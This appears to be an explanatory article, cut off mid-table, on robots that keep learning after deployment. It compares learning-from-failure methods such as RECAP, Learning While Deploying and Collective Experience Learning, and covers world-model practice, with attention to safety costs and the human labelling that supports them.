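# Robots that keep learning after deployment: learning from mistakes and internal simulation within safety limits

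## What does it mean for a working robot to improve itself?

Engineers usually train a learning robot's software once, before the robot starts work, and then freeze it. A self-improving robot keeps changing that software afterwards. It records what it did and how each attempt turned out, and further training on that record changes how it acts later. Some of these robots also practise in simulation.

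*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes two-armed robots that pack phone boxes. They put a manual, a charging cable, a charger, a phone case and a phone into their places in a box, then close it. The task takes two to three minutes. People taught the robots by demonstrating the task and then by taking over when a robot went wrong. After this training, the robots packed the box correctly in 79.2% of 120 test attempts. Five placements have to go right in a row, and a crooked charger can keep the lid from closing.

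If the owner froze the software at this point, the failure rate (the share of attempts in which the robot does not complete the task) would stay near 21% as long as the phones, the table and the robot stayed the same.

### Why a frozen robot can get worse

A working robot and its surroundings change over the years. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) sorts these changes by source. In the world around the robot, new objects arrive, the surroundings shift, and users want different things. The robot's body changes as joints wear, sensors drift and technicians replace parts. The knowledge in its models goes out of date, and over a long working life it needs skills that nobody trained it for. Engineers call gradual change in the surroundings or the body "drift". Some drift is quick, and *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) lists sensor noise that varies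 with temperature, motors that weaken as the battery runs down, and calibration that shifts with vibration.

Most measurements of the damage come from simulation. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up: where the camera sits, how well the camera and arm are calibrated to each other, how fast the control loop runs, how worn the gripper pads are, and seven other properties. Across eight recent robot models, success fell from 93.2% with no changes to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest. The smallest changes lowered success by about two points. Moving the main camera did the most harm, lowering success to 44.8% at the middle severity.

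Other tests show the same weakness. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), success dropped from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera view or the arm's starting position. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged only about 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot, though they handled altered lighting well. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), whose disturbances include delayed commands and noisy position readings, one model fell from 94% to 58% and another from 95% to 50%.

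Evidence that worn joints make a robot less successful is mixed. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) simulated worn gears and bearings in every joint of an arm, and one model's success rate fell from 97.0% to 29.5%. They then ran the same model on two real arms, one new and one with a year of use, and it succeeded 43% of the time on each. The equal results may understate the effect of wear, because the team had first trained the model on demonstrations from each arm. A model trained only on the new arm might have done worse after a year of use without retraining. New objects made a clear difference on the real hardware, where success at placing a bowl on a plate fell from 48% with the familiar pair to 16% when the bowl or plate looked different, over 25 attempts each.

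So current robot models are sensitive to the kinds of change that a long deployment brings. These experiments do not show how fast the failures of a robot that no longer learns would increase over a year of real work, because in nearly all of them the researchers introduced the change all at once and chose its severity.

### Policies, rewards and world models

A policy is the learned program that converts a robot's sensor readings and instruction into its next movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The phone-packing robots run a VLA called π0. It takes one image from the head camera, two from the wrist cameras, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. It outputs a short sequence of joint movements at a time.

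A rollout is one attempt at a task, real or simulated, recorded from start to end. A reward is a number that scores what happened in it. For the phone-packing robots, a person scores each rollout afterward with a yes or no.

Robots can learn from rollouts in two different ways. In imitation learning, someone shows the robot what to do, and training brings the policy closer to those movements. The policy learns in the same way from an intervention, in which a person takes over or corrects the robot during a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries movements and receives rewards, and training makes the movements that led to higher reward more likely. Nobody has to know the right movement in advance, but the robot has to find it by trying. This matters when the teachers are imperfect. In phone packing, six people driving the robots by remote control succeeded 23.3 percentage points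 less often than the best policy eventually did. That policy was trained with a method between the two, in which the robots imitated their own successful rollouts.

A yes-or-no label at the end of a long task provides little information. At 30 camera frames a second, a phone-packing rollout contains between 3,600 and 5,400 frames, and the label does not identify which of them held the mistake. A value function helps by estimating, from learned experience, how well the task will go from the present situation. A sharp fall in the estimate points to the moment when things went wrong.

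A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next if it takes a given action. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". A physics simulator makes similar predictions from written laws of motion and contact. Either one lets a policy practise without moving the robot. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of DayDreamer, whose world model turns each real step into many imagined ones. A four-legged robot using DayDreamer learned to roll over, stand and walk from scratch in about an hour, then took ten minutes to adapt to being pushed.

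### The fast loop and the slow loop

A robot that learns on the job runs two loops at once. In the fast loop, a fixed policy controls the robot. The simulated arm in LIBERO makes a new control step 20 times a second. Factory hardware can be faster. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes arms at a Siemens plant that require 500 commands a second, so software fills in the steps between less frequent commands. Because the policy stays fixed, the fast loop cannot stop the robot from repeating a mistake.

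The slow loop turns experience into an update, a lasting change to the policy or to another part of the software. Nguyen and colleagues put its usual pace at hours to months, and write it as

s′ = E(s, e, θ).

Here s is everything about the robot that may change: the policy, the perception software, the memory, the way it breaks a job into steps, and the settings that describe its body. e is the experience since the last update, and E is the operation that produces the new state s′ from the old one. θ stands for the settings of the learning procedure, which some robots may also revise. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades robots from L0 to L5 partly on that ability. In the fast loop, s does not change and each action is a = π(x), where π is the policy and x is what the robot senses.

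The formula alone would allow any change, so Nguyen and colleagues add a goal. The updates should maximize the robot's usefulness over its working life, minus penalties for changing faster than anyone can verify and for losing old abilities, while keeping the robot inside a safe region at every step.

The slow loop is the one that changes the policy, however often it runs. Timing does not always separate the loops clearly. Lee and colleagues' own method, for example, updates a policy during a rollout by comparing the motion the policy commanded with the motion the arm made. The comparison comes too late to affect the movements just executed, so it changes only later ones.

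### Which changes count as self-improvement

Not every robot that gets better has improved itself. Nguyen and colleagues apply three criteria, which they adapt from Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, a work mainly about software agents. A change counts as self-evolution, their term for self-improvement, only if it meets all of them:

- **Driven by experience.** The change comes from the robot's own rollouts, from data it generated or from human feedback, and it addresses a particular weakness.
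- **Persistent.** It alters the policy or another part of the robot's state for good.
- **Autonomous.** The robot has some means of starting exploration, reflection or reconfiguration itself, even if it also uses data that people collected earlier.

Self-improvement must come from the robot's own experience, so downloading a manufacturer's update that engineers trained on general data does not count, however much it helps. The improvement must also persist. A robot that drops a charger, works out a new plan and picks it up again recovers well, but its next rollout starts from the same policy. Zhou and colleagues also do not count such behaviour as evidence of improvement.

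Autonomy is the hardest of the three criteria to apply. Zhu and colleagues adapted a VLA to put bags of accessories into boxes at the Siemens plant in Erlangen. They tested the policy, reviewed its failures, recorded examples of recovery by operating the robot remotely, and retrained the policy, repeating this cycle until they had 2,535 recorded episodes. The policy changed permanently, and the changes were based on its failures. But people started every step, so this was careful, ordinary engineering.

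The phone-packing robots are a borderline case. After the initial teaching, *Learning from Fleet Experience* used no further human demonstrations or interventions. The robots supplied all the later movements that the policy learned from, and they received updated policies automatically. People still labelled each rollout and reset the table. Nguyen and colleagues allow human feedback, so the fleet arguably meets their definition. It would not meet the stricter definition in Jiang's *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which permits no human part in goals, actions, feedback or updates once the system has started. Zhou and colleagues would rank it L0, the lowest level on their scale, because its lasting changes depend on human labels.

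The looser definition also has a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues separate "active" self-evolution, which the robot initiates, from "passive" self-evolution, which is triggered only by outside data and control, and they classify more than half of their representative methods as passive. It is hard to see how a purely passive method meets the demand for autonomy. Still, the looser definition is probably more useful for robots at work. Gao and colleagues call full autonomy "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm", and a strict test would exclude a fleet of 96 robots that clearly learned from its own work.

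"Open-ended" learning goes further still, with no fixed end to the learning and no fixed list of tasks. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes an unlimited number of tasks that nobody knows in advance. Researchers disagree about what else the term requires. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) requires the robot to keep producing behaviour that is both new and suited to a goal. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas, 2023) proposes one core property, that things an observer finds new keep appearing without end. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) also requires that the observer can learn from them. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) found no rigorous definition in the earlier literature. The phone-packing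 robots are not open-ended on any of these accounts, because people chose the task and the robots got better at that task.

### Failure, harm and cost

A robot can improve in one respect and get worse in another. For example, a packing robot that learns to press harder may close more boxes but exceed its force limit more often. The failure rate is the share of tasks the robot doesn't complete. A safety violation is an event that breaks a physical limit, such as a collision or excessive force, and it can happen even in a rollout that succeeds. Researchers add up the violations during learning and call the total the safety cost. Operating cost is a separate measure that covers money, robot time, human work, wear and computing.

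With 96 robots learning together, success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The training took most of a working day, or roughly 660 robot-hours. A local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, and operators were on hand to label, reset and watch for danger. With only eight robots contributing, the learned policy did worse than the one it started from. A higher success rate also doesn't show that a robot is safe. Lee and colleagues, whose method raised success on real arms by more than 30 points, write that such gains "do not constitute safety guarantees". Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose separate measures for how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, how much of a burden the adaptation is while it lasts, and how often safety gets worse.

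A robot must act to learn, and its trials can break things or hurt people. Software agents mostly avoid this problem because they can often restore the earlier state after a bad attempt and try again. Zhou and colleagues list the obstacles for robots: resets are expensive, hardware fails, some actions can't be undone, and people often share the workspace. A robot also sees only part of what happened, through noisy sensors, so it has to repeat risky trials to learn anything reliable. If it plays safe by repeating only familiar movements, it never finds out whether another would work better. Simulation can replace many of the trials on hardware, but a physics simulator reproduces contact only approximately and a world model can predict wrongly, so at some point the robot has to try the new movement for real.

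## How does a robot learn from its own failures?

Adding all of a robot's own rollouts to the training data for the policy to imitate would not remove any mistakes, though it is the simplest way to use them. Suppose a robot grips a charger in two ways, each half the time. Grip A works 90% of the time and grip B 50%, so the robot succeeds in 70% of rollouts. A policy that imitates every rollout still uses each grip half the time, so its success rate stays at 70%.

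The result changes if someone marks each rollout as a success or a failure and the policy imitates only the successes. Out of 100 rollouts, 70 succeed, and 45 of those use grip A. The new policy therefore uses grip A about 64% of the time, and its success rate rises to about 76%. These labels are enough for some improvement, but only because the robot already varied its grip. If it had always used grip B, it would have no grip A successes to imitate.

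This signal gets weaker as tasks get longer. A successful rollout may include a clumsy movement from which the robot recovered, and the policy will imitate that too. Discarding a failed rollout loses the evidence about the mistake, and may also lose two minutes of good work that came before one bad placement. So the robot needs a signal showing which part of a rollout went wrong.

### Signals that locate a mistake

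An intervention gives the robot more information than a yes or no, because the person shows a better movement when the robot needs one. With demonstrations alone, the phone-packing robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 1.7% of test rollouts. Interventions raised this to 79.2% before the robots began learning on their own, so most of the improvement came from people.

Corrections can also do harm. When they came from only one robot, the success rate fell from 15.8% to 0.8% at a phone-charging task and from 63.3% to 1.7% at screwing a stool together. According to the paper, the policy may have fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Operators also differ in skill. When six people each tried to pack 20 phone boxes by remote control, two completed 19 and another completed 5. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, add that taking over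 disrupts the rollout and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed.

A robot can also use a learned model to measure its progress. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a model to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. The robot earns reward when a movement lowers the predicted number, and a prediction near zero counts as success. This let a fleet of robots practise with limited human supervision.

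A value function can work in much the same way. The one that Amin and colleagues trained predicts the number of steps left until success, with a minus sign, so that a higher value is better. Each step costs 1, and a failed rollout ends with a large extra penalty. The advantage of a stretch of movement is then

A = (reward during the stretch) + V(after) − V(before),

where V is the value function's estimate.

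Suppose the robot estimates that a task will take 60 more steps, so V(before) is −60. It then takes 10 steps, each counted as −1. If all goes as expected, 50 steps remain and the advantage is −10 − 50 + 60 = 0. If the charger slips and the new estimate is 75 steps, the advantage is −10 − 75 + 60 = −25, because the task is now expected to take 85 steps in total instead of 60. If the estimate instead drops to 40, the advantage is +10.

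Computing an advantage for each stretch of a failed rollout lets training treat the slip differently from the good work before it. How well this works depends on the value function, whose estimate must drop when the charger slips.

### RECAP: telling the policy which movements were good

In November 2025 Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, used advantages to train a VLA called π∗0.6. Their method, RECAP, repeats these steps:

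1. The robot attempts the task. People label each rollout as a success or failure, and in some rollouts they take over to correct mistakes.
2. The team trains the value function on all the data collected for the task so far, including the demonstrations.
3. A program computes the advantage of each recorded movement by looking 50 steps ahead, which is one second on these robots. If the advantage is above a threshold, the program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input for that moment. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
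4. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded movements, good and bad, with these labels attached.
5. When the robot goes back to work, its input always contains the positive label.

The policy thus learns what good and bad movements look like, and the fixed label makes it produce the good ones. Nothing has to be thrown away. In symbols, the improved policy is

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) × [π_ref(a | I, o) / π_ref(a | o)]^β.

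Here o is what the robot senses together with its instruction, a is a movement, and I stands for the positive label. The reference policy π_ref is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The fraction in brackets is greater than 1 for movements that are more common among the positive examples than in the data as a whole, so the formula makes those movements more likely. With β = 1 the formula reduces to π_ref(a | I, o), the policy running with the positive label. Larger values of β favor those movements more strongly, but Amin and colleagues found that high settings can make the robot move too aggressively. They mostly adjusted the threshold instead.

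During this stage, the team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new rollout data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, only about 10% counted. A positive label therefore means that a movement was among the better ones in the data, but the movement may still be poor if the policy was poor.

Each new round starts from the same pre-trained model, not from the previous round's policy. Amin and colleagues found that this helped stop unwanted changes from building up over several rounds.

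The researchers tested RECAP on two-armed robots that made espresso with a commercial machine, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. Their main measure was throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. They compared the final policy with one that had the same pre-training and then learned from demonstrations of the task, but not from its own attempts. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, the final policy had more than twice the throughput and about half the failure rate. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In longer runs, the robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

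Improvement was not always steady. On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 rollouts each, with no corrections from people. On box assembly, where each round used 600 rollouts without corrections and 360 with them, throughput fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level only after the second.

In another experiment, the team tried to remove one mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 rollouts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text describes this as learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that RECAP can remove a known mistake, but weaker evidence that a robot can do so without being shown how.

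People still judged every rollout, reset the scene and supplied many of the corrections. For the espresso task, the team collected 429 rollouts with corrections and 414 without. RECAP also has no special way of finding new solutions. It depends on chance variation in the policy's movements and on human intervention, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. If the robot never happens to try a better grip and nobody shows it one, the value function can score the current grip as bad but cannot generate a better one.

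### Learning While Deploying: shifting the policy towards higher value

With RECAP, the robots collect a batch of rollouts, the team retrains the policy, and the robots start again. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method, LWD, that continues training while the robots work. LWD runs on SOP, a system that Pan and colleagues presented earlier that year. Each robot uploads its rollouts and any interventions to one learner in the cloud, which sends back updated policies. No robot has to wait for the others. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, a finished rollout typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and a new policy reached the robots after 38 seconds.

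LWD gives a reward of 1 when a rollout ends in success and 0 otherwise. From these rewards it learns Q(s, a), the reward the robot can expect in the end if it carries out movement a in situation s. Each movement is a sequence lasting about one second. LWD also learns the distribution of the recorded movements' Q values in each situation, which is more informative than their average.

In an invented example, seven of ten recorded movements for one situation have a Q value of 0.2 and three have 0.9. The average, 0.41, does not show that some of the movements work well. LWD instead uses a quantile, the lowest Q value for which at least a share τ of the movements are at or below it. With τ = 0.57 the quantile is 0.2, and with τ = 0.87 it is 0.9. A higher τ therefore gives a more optimistic estimate of what the robot can achieve from that situation.

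LWD lowers τ when the estimate is uncertain, which makes the estimate more cautious. It starts from a base value and subtracts up to 0.3 as the distribution spreads out. The base value is 0.6 while the policy trains on old recordings and 0.9 once the robots are at work. In the example, these settings give roughly the two values of τ above, so the same situation would count as poor at first and promising later.

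These estimates carry the final reward back to earlier movements. The training target for a movement is

Q target = r + γ^H × (the τ-quantile for the next situation),

where r is any reward received during the movement, H is its length in control steps, and γ, set to 0.9999, makes later rewards count slightly less. A movement that leads to a promising situation gets a high Q value even if that particular rollout later fails. Good work before a mistake can therefore keep its credit.

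The next step is to change the policy. LWD aims for

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

The reference policy π_β, which the robots learned from demonstrations, stays fixed. The exponential makes movements with higher Q values more likely, and a smaller λ strengthens this effect. Suppose two movements are equally likely under the reference policy and have Q values of 0.9 and 0.4. With λ = 2, the setting in these experiments, the better movement gets a probability of 56% and the other 44%. With λ = 0.1, the better one would get more than 99%. A very large λ leaves the policy almost the same as the reference.

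A small λ makes the policy favor movements with high Q values more strongly, but it also makes the policy follow any errors in those values more closely. Even small shifts can add up, because the formula applies to each of the 180 to 300 one-second movements in a task of three to five minutes. If the reference policy gives a movement zero probability, the new policy does too, whatever the Q value.

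The VLA produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several stages. Tracing the effect of Q back through all these stages requires a lot of computation and is unstable. To apply the formula, LWD instead uses a method called adjoint matching, which works out from Q how the finished movement should change and turns this into a separate training target for each stage.

Wang and colleagues trained one shared policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking a grocery store, such as putting items into a freezer or correcting misplaced ones. The other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. The researchers first trained the policy on 652.5 hours of recordings. About a third of these showed failures, mostly from "play" sessions in which people deliberately explored what could go wrong. The robots then worked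 and learned for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

| Method | Four grocery tasks and four long tasks | Four long tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Imitation with interventions | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| LWD, recordings only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LWD, after learning at work | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The average score rose from 0.76 to 0.95. Well over half of that gain came from training on the recordings, before the robots had learned anything at work. The four hours of work mattered more on the long tasks, where they raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91. When the team replaced the whole distribution of values with a single number per situation, the final score on the long tasks was 0.78 instead of 0.91.

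Wang and colleagues report a 95% overall success rate, but that is generous because the long tasks were scored with partial credit. On the grocery tasks, a rollout either passed or failed. On the long tasks, evaluators scored each of five to eight stages, giving half a point for a small imperfection or a single retry. A score of 0.91 for making tea is therefore the average credit per stage, not the share of teas completed. If a task had six stages and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, the robot would complete all six in 57% of rollouts. The true figure could be higher, because half points lower the score without ruining the tea, and because failures may cluster in a few rollouts.

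More than half of the recorded hours were demonstrations by people, who also supplied the play sessions. During the four hours of learning, people watched the robots and took over when a rollout needed correcting. Wang and colleagues note that LWD has no explicit model of safety. Spilling hot water and wasting time both lower the Q value only through their effect on the final success label.

### Collective Experience Learning: searching for successes that match a failure

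RECAP and LWD both depend on a learned estimate of value. In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* proposed Collective Experience Learning (CEL), which does not need one. CEL pools the rollouts of many robots. When a robot fails, CEL searches the other rollouts for passages in which a robot was in a similar position and succeeded, then trains the policy on those passages more often.

The method has four steps:

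1. **Collect.** Robots work on their own, and a person marks each rollout as a success or failure. Successes go into a shared store that keeps only recent rollouts. The policy never imitates movements from a failed rollout.
2. **Describe.** A program turns each moment into a list of numbers that captures what the cameras saw and how the robot's joints were positioned. The image part comes from an unchanging copy of the VLA's vision component, so that old and new rollouts remain comparable while the policy changes.
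3. **Search.** The program takes up to three seconds of the failed rollout, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. It looks in every stored success for the most similar passage. The two passages may run at somewhat different speeds, but events must occur in the same order. The program keeps the ten best matches and adds one second before and after each.
4. **Practise.** Movements in the matching passages receive a higher priority, and the policy trains on them more often.

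After each search, every movement keeps 88% of its old priority and gains up to 1 point, depending on how much of the movement lies inside a matching passage. A new movement starts at 0.5. If one search selects it in full, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while a similar movement outside the passage drops to 0.44. The selected movement then appears in training about three times as often as the other, and almost six times as often after a second failure of the same kind. Training therefore gradually shifts toward problems that keep recurring and away from those that have stopped.

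In a simplified task made of independent stages, a robot gains most from practising the stages it fails most often. One extra example of success at a stage improves the policy in proportion to the square of that stage's failure rate, so an example from a stage that fails 20% of the time is worth 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time.

The team tried the method on five tasks, each time starting from a policy that people had taught. They tested each policy in 120 rollouts, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. The results below are for the largest fleet on each task.

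| Task | Robots learning | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| Average | | 19.0% | 2.67% |

The gains on phone charging and phone packing are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The change on flowers is one rollout out of 120, which is too small to indicate improvement or decline. The test robots had not taken part in the learning, so the improvement carries over to other robots of the same model. The study did not test other robot models, and each task had its own policy.

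The search made a big difference in an experiment with 16 phone-packing robots. The robots started with a success rate of 79.2%, and the full method raised it to 86.7%. When the policy instead imitated all stored successes equally, without the search, the rate fell to 64.2%.

This is surprising because imitating successes helped in the example of the two grips. The paper includes a proof that it should help, but the proof assumes that the successes come from the current policy and that the update is very small. In the experiment, the team updated the policy many times, using successes from older versions of it. The method is also sensitive to its settings, so an owner who chose slightly different ones could have ended up with a worse robot. The success rate fell to 57.5% when the team left out the extra second on each side of a match, and to 70.8% when movements kept 80% of their old priority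 instead of 88%.

Larger fleets also did better at phone packing. With the time per robot held constant, the success rate was 50.8% with four robots, 70.8% with eight, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The fleets of four and eight ended up worse than the starting policy. Success also fell from 81.7% to 75.0% with eight robots assembling stools, and from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots charging phones. The paper suggests that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures they encounter.

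A small fleet might still be able to learn this way. Larger fleets also collected more rollouts in total, and the study did not test whether eight robots could catch up by working twelve times as long. That might be enough, or they might need the variety that comes from many robots and workstations. For an owner with only a few robots, this is probably the most important open question about the method.

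The labelling and resetting that people still did added up: the 96-robot run produced 9,834 rollouts.

### Which method works best?

Both 2026 studies reported better results with their own methods than with RECAP, but neither comparison is very informative. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, RECAP reached 75.0% on phone packing and CEL reached 98.3%. This version of RECAP had one round of learning, and its starting policy had never trained with advantage labels. RECAP also learned from only 458 new rollouts and 978 earlier ones, while the 96 robots using CEL produced nearly ten thousand, so more data could explain much of the gap.

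The comparison by Wang and colleagues is closer. Their version of RECAP had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, which gave it more new experience than LWD. But LWD also trained on the play sessions and on earlier successes and failures, which RECAP did not use. The result is stronger evidence for the whole LWD package, including its data, than for one formula over another.

RECAP and LWD can learn directly from a failed rollout because their value estimates distinguish the good parts from the bad. If those estimates are wrong, the policy learns the wrong behavior. CEL doesn't rely on such estimates, but it needs a large store of successes. If no robot has recovered from a certain kind of slip, CEL's search won't find a useful example. All three methods began with policies that people had taught, and none of the studies shows a robot learning a long task from its failures alone.

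### Which component caused the failure?

All three methods change the policy after a failure, which is the right fix only if the policy caused the failure. Some robots also use a world model to choose movements and a learned success detector to decide when a task is complete, and either can cause a failure.

Suppose a robot leaves a charger crooked in its box and moves on to the next item. The policy may have made a poor movement. The world model may have wrongly predicted that a bad movement would drop the charger neatly into place. Or the success detector may have accepted the crooked charger as correct, so the robot never tried again. More practice at placing chargers would help if the policy was at fault, but it wouldn't fix the world model or the detector. A faulty detector can even undo the benefit of practice by labeling failures as successes for the policy to imitate.

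Engineers can narrow down which component caused a failure if the robot records what each one produced. They can compare the world model's prediction with what the cameras saw afterwards, and the detector's output with a person's judgment. If the prediction and the detector's output were both right, the policy is the most likely cause. The cause will not always be clear, because one fault can lead to another. A poor policy may bring the robot into unfamiliar situations where the world model predicts badly, and a policy trained with a faulty detector will have learned the detector's errors.

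The three studies avoided most of this problem because no world model chose the robots' movements and the success labels did not depend on a learned detector that could drift along with the policy. Replacing people as judges of success is difficult. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) lists four components that robotics still lacks, including the ability to judge progress and success from video and language.

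Even when people judge the results, the cause of a failure can be hard to find, partly because a mistake may cause no trouble until much later. For example, a crooked charger may not matter until the robot tries to close the lid. CEL searches with only the last three seconds of the failed rollout, so it would probably find successful lid closings, even though the mistake was in placing the charger. RECAP uses a one-second lookahead, so it can trace the failure to the right movement only if the value function gives a crooked charger a lower score at once. LWD can pass information back over longer periods, but it too works only if the crookedness is visible to the cameras.

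The fault may also lie outside the learned components. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their rollouts while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs, even though all received the same policy updates. The cause could have been a badly calibrated arm, a camera, the layout of a table or the way an operator judged the results. Software faults can also produce misleading training data. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, a movement computed for the old situation may arrive late and be recorded with the wrong camera images. The team built checks to discard such movements, because the policy would otherwise have been trained on them without any error message.

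## How does a robot practise in an internal simulation, and when does that mislead it?

The methods described so far learn from real rollouts, so a robot has to drop a charger before any robot can learn from that mistake. A world model lets a robot learn from predicted experience as well. The robot can use the model's predictions to check a movement before making it, or train its policy on sequences of predictions, called imagined rollouts. Training on wrong predictions can permanently change the policy, while an error during a check affects only one decision.

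### Checking a movement before making it

The simulation behind a check does not have to be learned. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. As it drove, the robot repeatedly ran its possible next moves through the simulator and rated what would happen to itself and to a second robot, which stood in for a person. If the second robot was heading for a hole, the first robot rated moves that blocked the other's path highest and made one of them. When two such robots headed for the hole at once, the first robot sometimes switched between them until it was too late to stop either, because of how it chose among its predictions rather than any error in them.

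People can write such a simulator for wheeled robots on a flat surface. Writing one for a zip on a soft backpack is much harder, so researchers train models on recordings instead. To plan with a learned model, the robot generates many sequences of movements, then predicts and scores the result of each. It makes the first movement of the best sequence and plans again from new camera images, so an error in one prediction does not carry over into the next plan. Finn and Levine used this method with predicted video in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2017) to make an arm push objects towards chosen positions.

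The main obstacle is how long each prediction takes. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a video model that takes just under two seconds to predict 25 moments as seen by several cameras. At the rate used there, they cover about 1.7 seconds of movement. A robot that compared ten candidate movements one after another would stand still for almost 20 seconds before each short movement. Cosmos, a larger video model from Nvidia, needs more than ten minutes for a prediction of that length.

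Slow predictions are less of a problem during training, when no robot has to act on them immediately. The recent work on VLAs therefore uses world models mostly for practice, though Nguyen and colleagues also propose using one to check each update before the robot adopts it.

### The practice loop

The robot first tries the real task, and researchers train the world model on the recordings. Simulated practice then starts from a recorded situation. The policy outputs a movement, the world model predicts the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to produce its next movement. Another learned model scores the result, and training shifts the policy towards movements that scored well. The robot then tries the real task again with the new policy, and the new recordings improve the world model. A physics simulator built from a real failure can replace the world model in this loop.

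Zhou and colleagues call a change to a robot "physically grounded" only if it depends on what happened when the robot acted, either in the real world or in a physics simulator. A change that comes only from a learned world model does not qualify.

DayDreamer, whose four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour, was an early example of this loop on real hardware. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems often learned a separate model for each task because their models and datasets were small. Many also predicted a compact numerical summary of the scene instead of images, which suits a small policy trained from scratch. But a VLA gets much of its ability from earlier training on real photographs, and *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the VLA needs predicted images to use that training. Most newer systems therefore use video generators as world models.

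### RISE: scoring a few seconds at a time

Yang and colleagues tested their method, RISE, on three tasks with a two-armed robot. The robot picked colored bricks off a moving conveyor and sorted them into bins, packed clothes into a backpack and zipped it, and closed a box around a cup by folding the flaps and tucking in a tab. The policy was π0.5, an earlier relative of π∗0.6.

The world model has two parts. The first predicts video from three cameras, given recent frames and the next 50 joint commands. Yang and colleagues started with a video generator that worked from written descriptions and trained it on large collections of robot recordings until it could generate video from movements. Each training batch covered only a few tasks but included many different movements for each, so the model had to learn how movements change what happens.

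The second part is a value function that scores progress from the images and the instruction. Its training combined two targets. One is the share of the rollout that has already passed, so a frame halfway through a demonstration counts as 0.5. This produces a smooth score that hardly reacts when a brick slips. The other target passes the final result, +1 for success or −1 for failure, back to earlier frames, much as LWD does. It makes the score react to slips but also makes it less steady. The advantage of a proposed movement is

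A = (average V over the predicted frames) − V(now).

Suppose the robot is holding a blue brick and V is 0.40. If it moves towards the blue bin and V averages 0.46 over the predicted frames, the advantage is +0.06. If it moves towards the yellow bin and the average is 0.30, the advantage is −0.10. (These numbers are invented.)

The policy then learns much as it does in RECAP, but with ten grades of advantage instead of two labels. The policy receives the top grade as part of its input and proposes a sequence of movements. The world model then grades the sequence, and the policy learns to link the sequence with that grade. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation and contains at most two of these sequences, which together last a little over three seconds. Yang and colleagues set this limit because errors in generated video build up. The world model doesn't have to predict the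 end of the task, since the value function can score an unfinished attempt.

| Method | Sorting bricks | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Imitation with human corrections | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning on the real robot (PPO) | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Adjusting only the policy's starting noise (DSRL) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
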